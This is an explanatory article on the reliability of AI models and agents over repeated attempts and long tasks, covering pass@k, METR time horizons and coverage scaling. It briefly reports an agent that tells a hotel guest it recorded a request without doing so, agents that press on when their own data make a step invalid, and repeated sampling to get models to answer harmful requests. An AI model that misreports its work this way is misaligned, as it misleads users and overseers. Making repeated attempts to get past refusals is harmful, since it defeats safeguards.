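This split varies greatly between models. GPT-6.2 Astra solves hardly any more questions with four attempts than with one, because it gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four attempts at a question give a mixture of right and wrong answers 31% of the time. Someone who can recognise a right answer would therefore gain much more from retrying Flash-Lite than Astra.

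Switching to another model doesn't always help either, because different models often fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of 108 attempts at that variant, 78 failed, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. Most of the recurring failures involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and 73% were classified as errors in visual perception, such as a miscount or a misjudged position. Refusals made up 3% of all failures and came only from Anthropic's models. If refusals and answers cut off at the length limit had counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on families instead of 63.0%.

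More reasoning effort mainly removes intermittent failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 was 97.9% at both low and high effort, so the extra reasoning did not let it solve more questions. But it solved them more consistently, with pass^4 rising from 90.7% to 97.5% and family pass^4 from 74.3% to 92.4%. Its reasoning was still short at high effort, averaging 204 tokens, up from 14 at low effort.

Higher effort helps much more on mathematical and symbolic questions than on visual ones. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Gemini 4 Neon used about twelve times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort and did no better. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% on families with no working and 45% at high effort.

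The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they chose the variants in a similar way with seven models. The exam therefore has a much larger share of questions that confuse language models than an ordinary user would ask, so these scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers didn't select questions based on those models' failures. The newer models may still share the weaknesses of their predecessors.

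The questions are also short, so the exam doesn't measure how well a model keeps going through a long task. They are "easy" only in a relative sense, since people got 90.8% of the original questions right, slightly less than the twelve best models scored on single attempts across the whole exam. Nobody tested whether a person could answer 16 times without a mistake.

### Twenty attempts at the same office task

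Agents have more opportunities to fail because they must also take the right actions. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but it never changes the record. Someone reading only the conversation would think the task had succeeded.

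Microsoft built Thinkingbox to catch such cases. It contains 507 tasks from five invented organisations, including a shop, a car insurer and a bank's internal IT desk. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the organisation's records. A second language model plays the customer and reveals some details only when the agent asks. Automatic checks then compare the final records with the correct ones, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure.

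*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) reports the results of 20 attempts per task. The last column in this table shows the share of a model's successes that came from tasks it never failed, calculated by dividing the second figure by the first.

| Model | pass@1 | All 20 attempts correct | Successes on tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
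| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average score on single attempts, but Opus 5 completed about 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.4 completed only 128. GPT-5.4 never completed 45 tasks and had mixed results on the remaining 334. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average score than GPT-5.4, yet it completes almost twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. A company that chose an agent by average score alone could easily pick the less reliable one.

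An inconsistent agent can still be useful to someone who can check the result and try again. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. But a real business can't restore its records before each attempt as Thinkingbox does, and a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong customer. On average, 80% of a model's failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, which can phrase its replies differently each time.

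Results vary in longer professional work too. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, had five models repeat 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, five times each. They sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. The result changed group between attempts on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

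Five attempts give a rough measure of how often a model's result changes. In a separate round of 87 tasks, which included the same 50, Sonnet 4.6's result changed on only 25% of tasks. At that rate, it would have changed on about 13 of the 50, but it changed on 23.

The same researchers analysed public results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test mentioned earlier, where five agents had made five attempts at each of 66 tasks. Agents passed on the first attempt in 180 cases, but in 68 of those (38%), the agent failed the same task at least once in later attempts. A single pass on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the task every time.

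### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to separate the causes of unreliability using OSWorld, a test in which an agent operates desktop software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then changed one possible cause at a time and measured pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed.

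Random sampling did not explain all of the inconsistency between attempts. The researchers ran three small open models at temperature 0, with the batch-invariant programs described earlier. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. All three models still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others, probably because the screen was not exactly the same each time. Even cosmetic changes to the desktop, which left the tasks themselves unchanged, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

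Rewriting the tasks to spell out what the automatic checker would look for raised pass^3 for every model the researchers tried. It rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from reasonable interpretations of a vague request.

Feedback after a failed attempt helped even more. A simulated user told the agent what was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. This raised Kimi's pass^3 to 63.4%, compared with 49.6% when the agent learned only that it had failed. Both figures require a user who can tell when an attempt has failed.

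An agent may also choose a different plan each time, and some plans are more likely to fail than others. The researchers had a model study several earlier attempts and write a plan based on what had worked, which the agent then followed. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's had dropped from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers labeled the earlier attempts using the true results, which a user would not normally have.

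Some failures are systematic, and removing the variation between attempts would not fix them. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents factory data to analyse in stages. At some points, the agent's own calculations would show that the next step was invalid, for example because the measuring instrument was too imprecise. On closely matched decisions, the agents correctly continued 92% of the time when the data allowed it, but correctly held back only 19% of the time when it did not. Ten of the 13 agents completed none of the 18 tasks that required switching to a different analysis on the first attempt. This is too consistent to be chance, and further attempts would probably repeat the mistake. Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop raised the best one's rate of correctly holding back from 23% to 79%, but the other twelve stayed below 50%.

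### Whether reliability improves more slowly than accuracy

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 problems from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves searching the web and working with files. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail.

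Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- *Consistency* measures whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- *Robustness* measures how well accuracy holds up when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- *Predictability* measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Over two years, accuracy rose steadily, while this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. These results correct an early version of the work, which gave every task with mixed outcomes a consistency of zero and in which agents could find some of GAIA's answers in a file or online.

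How reliable an agent appears over repeated attempts depends on the definition of reliability. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails.

| Success rate p | Outcome consistency | Chance that five attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
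| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |

Outcome consistency is a poor guide to how often an agent gets every attempt right. Rabanser and colleagues chose a measure that does not depend directly on accuracy, which suits someone who needs to predict what an agent will do. An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 90% on every task is far more useful, but its outcome consistency stays the same. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55 and one with 80.0% scores 0.85.

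This may also explain why small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, as Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports. The researchers suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task, but small models may instead fail more tasks every time. Robustness, which makes up another third of the overall score, had little room to improve, since even the lowest-scoring of the 15 agents got 0.84.

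Other parts of the finding don't depend on that formula. Many agents still do worse when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. Their stated confidence now matches their accuracy better on average, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at expressing more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

Pass^k gives a more favourable picture of recent progress. In Humanity's First Exam, three pairs of older and newer models allow a fair comparison, because none of them belonged to the group that the researchers used to select the questions:

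| Older and newer model | One attempt fails | At least one of four attempts fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.8% → 2.7% | 18.1% → 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7% → 8.8% | 23.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 14.3% → 6.6% | 19.3% → 8.5% |

Both kinds of failure fell by similar proportions, between 47% and 79%, so on these short questions reliability kept pace with accuracy.

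On Thinkingbox, reliability has sometimes improved by a larger proportion than accuracy. Claude Opus 5 is only about a point more accurate than GPT-5.4 but completes nearly twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. Between Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 57.4%, while the share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts rose from 3.2% to 17.6%. This second comparison is rough because the Kimi-K2.6 figures come from Microsoft's earlier account, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by almost 6 points between that account and the later paper. Even the most reliable agent in these results fails more than half of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

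Sediqin and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether newer models repeat their successes more reliably. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to repeat 11 of its 19 first-attempt passes, while the newer GPT-6.1 Sol failed to repeat 11 of 37. Claude Opus 5 failed to repeat 12 of 34, and Opus 5.5 failed to repeat 13 of 47. These numbers are small, and the agents came from public submissions that may have used different scaffolds. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5, so a new version may be steadier at one kind of work and less steady at another.

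## Why success falls as a task gets longer

Most questions in Humanity's First Exam take a person about a minute. People now give agents tasks that would take a skilled person hours, with hundreds of steps such as finding a file, changing a line of code and running a test. The agent can make a mistake at each step. How quickly the success rate falls with length depends on whether the model can correct its mistakes and on how many of the steps are difficult.

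### One chance of failure at every step

In the simplest model, a task has n steps (n now counts steps, not attempts). Each step is correct with probability q, regardless of what happened at the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that the first two steps are both correct is q × q, and the chance that all n are correct is

p = qⁿ

If q, the chance that a model gets each step right, is 99%, the model completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the model needs a q of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%, which is about one mistake in a thousand steps.

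| Success per step, q | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which shows that the success rate falls to a level s after ln s / ln q steps. Raising q from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) concludes that scores on short tasks can suggest that progress has almost stopped while models are still getting much better at long ones.

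### LeCun's argument and the effect of repairs

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that language models had no future, on a slide titled *Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed*. (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) If each token has a probability e of making a correct answer unreachable, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

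The argument wrongly assumes both that errors are independent and that they can't be corrected. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, a 10,000-token answer would be correct less than once in 20,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models often write that much and get the right answer, partly because they can detect a mistake and start again, as in the coat example.

Repairs are easy to add to the formula. If a model repairs a fraction f of its errors, a step leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − q)(1 − f), so

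p = (1 − (1 − q)(1 − f))ⁿ

If 1% of steps contain an error and nine in ten errors are repaired, the lasting error rate is 0.1%, and a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so tasks can be ten times as long at the same success rate.

Unless the model repairs every error, p still approaches zero for a long enough task. The formula still declines exponentially, as LeCun argued, but the decline may only matter for tasks longer than anyone needs. To repair an error, the model also needs something that reveals it, such as a failed test or a sum that doesn't add up, and a way to undo it. The hotel agent that promised a quiet room had no failed test to alert it, and a payment to the wrong customer may be impossible to get back.

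Errors that depend on each other can make success more likely than the simple formula predicts. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of its steps on average, but every first mistake leads to nine more. An attempt of 100 steps still contains one mistake on average, but because mistakes come in groups of ten, about 90% of attempts contain none. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the same average rate, only 37% of attempts would contain none. The average accuracy of a step is therefore not enough to predict how often whole tasks succeed.

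Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 98 of the 100 steps are routine, with a success rate of 99.99% each, and two are hard, with a success rate of 70% each. The whole task succeeds 0.9999⁹⁸ × 0.7² ≈ 49% of the time. Adding another 100 routine steps lowers this only to 48%. If all the steps were equally hard, doubling the task's length would lower its success rate from 49% to 24%. Raising the success rate of each hard step to 90% would raise the original task's success rate to 80%, but making only the routine steps perfect would leave it at about 49%.

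In the Django task described earlier, choosing where to search for the code was a decisive step of this kind. Success on such tasks depends on how many hard decisions they contain, and long tasks usually contain more.

### Experiments with long chains of simple steps

Early experiments seemed to support LeCun. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, and mapped each problem as a network of small steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but almost never succeeded with two four-digit numbers. The models often carried out single steps correctly, especially ones that resembled their training data, but failed to combine them, and early mistakes spread to later steps. *Faith and Fate* also proved that, under assumptions similar to LeCun's, the chance of an error approaches 100% exponentially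 as such problems grow. These models predate reasoning models, and an agent that can run a program can now compute the product directly.

Even so, following a plan over many steps is a separate skill, and Sinha and colleagues designed a test to isolate it. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning.

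All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

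This could happen because models find longer text harder to handle, or because their own earlier mistakes lead them to make more. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect when the history was entirely correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. A text full of wrong totals makes another wrong total a more likely continuation. Larger models handled length better but were just as vulnerable to their own mistakes.

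Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Those that wrote out their working before each answer stayed just as accurate even when every previous answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so they work out each new turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the text also helped models that answered without working, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. When a conversation has accumulated mistakes, starting a new one with the correct facts may therefore work better than continuing.

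The researchers then gave the leading models of 2025 many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the simple formula applied, GPT-5 would leave about one error uncorrected in every 10,000 steps.

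Adding numbers is much more uniform than real work, where an agent must choose among many actions and several plans may be correct. Good results on this test therefore don't guarantee good results on long real tasks. Self-conditioning does seem to carry over to such tasks, since Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents that shopped online, searched the web and carried out household tasks in a simulation.

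### Whether long tasks fail at random

When a long task fails, it helps to know whether another attempt would fail in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a systematic part, the *bias*, and a random part, the *variance*:

error = bias² + variance

They usually made at least 30 attempts per question. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes.

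The measure is easiest to understand when each attempt either passes (1) or fails (0). If the success rate is p, the average squared distance from a pass is 1 − p. The bias is the average result's distance from a pass, 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Of the two models compared earlier, the one that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest has an error-incoherence of 0, while the one that solves every problem 60% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.6, even though retries could fix all of its failures. So a value well below 1 doesn't mean most failures are permanent.

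The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models worked on a group of questions, the more random their errors were. This could be because models work longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more random. This doesn't prove that working longer causes the randomness, because a model may write more when it has started on an uncertain path.

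Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of small models. On the hardest questions, their errors were just as random or more random, although this trend was noisy.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam fit the same pattern. Its working was short, and most of its failures recurred on every attempt. Retrying is more likely to fix a failure on a long task, so retries are more valuable there if someone can recognise a correct result.

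Length also matters much more for some kinds of work than for others. A 2026 experiment ran ten models on 396 tasks of different durations, with 23,392 attempts in total. In software engineering, the agents' *graceful degradation score* fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on long ones, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The number of difficult steps in a task also depends on the plan a model chooses. The strongest models had the highest rate of "meltdowns", at up to 19%, because they tried ambitious plans that sometimes spiralled out of control.

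### Time horizons and the half-life model

Steps are hard to define in real work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. They timed people with relevant expertise, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the times at which this curve crosses those success rates.

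A horizon of two hours doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes. It also doesn't mean that the model solves every two-hour task on half of its attempts, since it may solve half of these tasks every time and never solve the others.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, suggested a simple explanation for the curves in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate on a task of length t is

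p = 0.5^(t / H)

where H is the 50% horizon. This is the qⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and it has the same form as radioactive decay. The success rate is 50% at H, 25% at twice H and 12.5% at three times H. The 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only 1/69 of it.

This prediction can be tested against METR's estimates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and METR published those for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

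| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min | 0.07 |

All three ratios are well below 0.32, though the one for Opus 4.6 is the least certain because METR's tests at the time had few tasks long enough to estimate a 14-hour horizon precisely. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time has to give it much shorter tasks than the half-life model predicts.

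A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce such low ratios. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with each additional hour of task length on half of the tasks, and with each additional 16 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all tasks is then about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks cause many failures even at short lengths, while the easy ones keep the overall success rate from collapsing at long lengths. The failure rate could therefore be constant for each kind of task but not for the whole collection.

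Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the half-life model. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas under a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 80% of three-minute tasks would complete only about 11% of thirty-minute tasks (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Difficulty rose again beyond 30 minutes, so extending an AI system's horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement than extending it from 3 minutes to 30.

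Human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for this. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, and relies on estimates for tasks that nobody completed. Including the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is much more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, it could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

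METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks in January 2026. The new values were generally within the margins of error of the old ones (METR, 2026).

### Week-long tasks and real work in November 2026

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, since few people can spend a week on a test task.

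The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while it had rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There are only a few tasks that require judgment, so the rate of progress on them is hard to estimate.

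OpenAI published figures from its own offices in the same week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
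| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may have learned what to delegate. Agents were more successful in October on tasks of four to eight hours than in March on tasks half as long. If that improvement is real, the horizon at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have almost quadrupled.

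These figures don't fit a constant failure rate either. The tasks in the lower row are about twice as long as those in the upper row, so a constant failure rate would make their success rate the square of the upper row's, which is 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%. Success fell more slowly with length than the half-life model predicts, as it would in a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Selection may also contribute, if researchers delegate a long task only when it looks suitable.

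The results are still far short of METR's 40-hour working week. If the two October figures represent tasks of three and six hours, a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through them, crosses 50% success at about 2 hours 20 minutes, roughly a seventeenth of that week. It crosses 80% at about 17 minutes. This calculation is crude because it uses only two points, but it shows that when success declines slowly with length, tasks must be much shorter to raise it from 50% to 80%.

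The writer Ramez Naam argues from such numbers that benchmark horizons are misleading. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with the METR horizons expected from the same models' scores on other benchmarks, which are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

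The two horizons measure different things, so a gap of this size doesn't have to mean that the benchmark is wrong. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. At OpenAI, an attempt counts as a failure if a person has to step in, which may happen because the request was vague. As described earlier, agents that operated desktop software did better once the researchers spelled out what the checker would look for. The human times may not be comparable either. An employee who knows the code may need 20 minutes for a change that would take an outside expert several hours, so the same job could count as longer in a benchmark than at the company. The factors of 33 and 41 also rest on horizons that Naam derived from other benchmarks, not on METR's direct measurements of those models.

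But these explanations don't help someone who wants to give an agent real work, since real requests are often vague and nobody has written a program to check the result. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

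For such a person, the kind of task may be a better guide than its length. Between August and mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. That gap of 54 percentage points is about five times the gap in completion rate between tasks of two to four hours and tasks of four to eight hours.

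## Making many attempts when a correct one can be recognised

A perfect checker accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one. With such a checker, even an agent that succeeds on only 25% of its attempts is useful, because one success is enough. The user's success rate is then pass@k, also called *coverage*. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, comes close to a perfect checker. Most other checkers make mistakes that reduce the benefit, so the perfect case shows the most that repeated attempts can achieve.

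### How many attempts one problem takes

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reaching 95% coverage takes k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. When p is unknown, the pass@k formula given earlier estimates coverage from counted attempts.

| Success rate p | Average attempts until the first success | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
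|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If k attempts all fail, p is probably below 3/k. A hundred failures with no success make a success rate above 3% unlikely, but a rate of 0.5% would still be hard to tell from zero.

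### Why a whole test improves more slowly

Suppose a model has a success rate of 50% on half of a test's problems and 1% on the other half. Its average success rate is 25.5%, but putting that average into the coverage formula gives a far too optimistic forecast:

| Attempts per problem | Coverage of the easy half | Coverage of the hard half | Coverage of the whole test | Forecast from the average rate |
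|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

Ten attempts solve nearly all the easy problems, so further gains come only from the hard ones. Bay and Yearick prove that a forecast based on the average success rate is always too high for more than one attempt, unless every problem has the same success rate.

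The problems in a real test have a range of success rates. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts, whereas on a single problem with a p of 50%, ten attempts reduce the chance of failure to about 0.1%. The share 1/(k + 1) very nearly follows a *power law*, meaning that it shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of k.

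Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, so progress depends on how many problems lie that close to zero. If the density of success rates near zero is C × p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants, the unsolved share for large k is approximately

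C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which contributes a constant once b is fixed. An even spread has b = 1 and C = 1, so the formula gives 1/k. With a smaller b, more problems have success rates near zero, so progress is slower. When b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law can arise only from a spread of this shape.

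They checked the explanation against existing records of repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. As attempts increased, the chance of failure on each problem or request fell exponentially, as the coverage formula predicts, while the average across them usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no group of requests with success rates near zero, so its average fell faster than a power law.

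If 20% of a test's problems have a success rate of zero, coverage can approach but never exceed 80%. Coverage that is nearing a ceiling can look much the same as coverage that follows a slow power law over a limited number of attempts, so making many more attempts may be the only way to tell them apart.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this approach with an experiment in *Large Language Monkeys*, whose title refers to the idea that a monkey typing at random for long enough would eventually produce any given text. They had models independently attempt each problem in tests of mathematics and programming up to 10,000 times, and each of the 300 real software faults in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times.

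| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |

The best system of the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per fault. A much weaker model overtook it by making repeated attempts and checking them with automatic tests. Repeated attempts also improved the results of Gemma-2B, a very small model, by a factor of more than 300 on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The improvement would have been far larger if the model's ability had been spread evenly across the problems. With a success rate of 0.02% on every problem, 10,000 attempts per problem would have solved about 86% of them.

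The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little code. Repeated attempts helped these models a great deal on MATH, where they occasionally produced a correct answer, but did not help on tasks where they never did.

A model could also reach a correct final answer by luck. To check this, the researchers read 105 workings that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on school mathematics problems. They judged over 90% valid, including most of the workings for problems the model rarely solved.

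### The ceiling on FrontierMath

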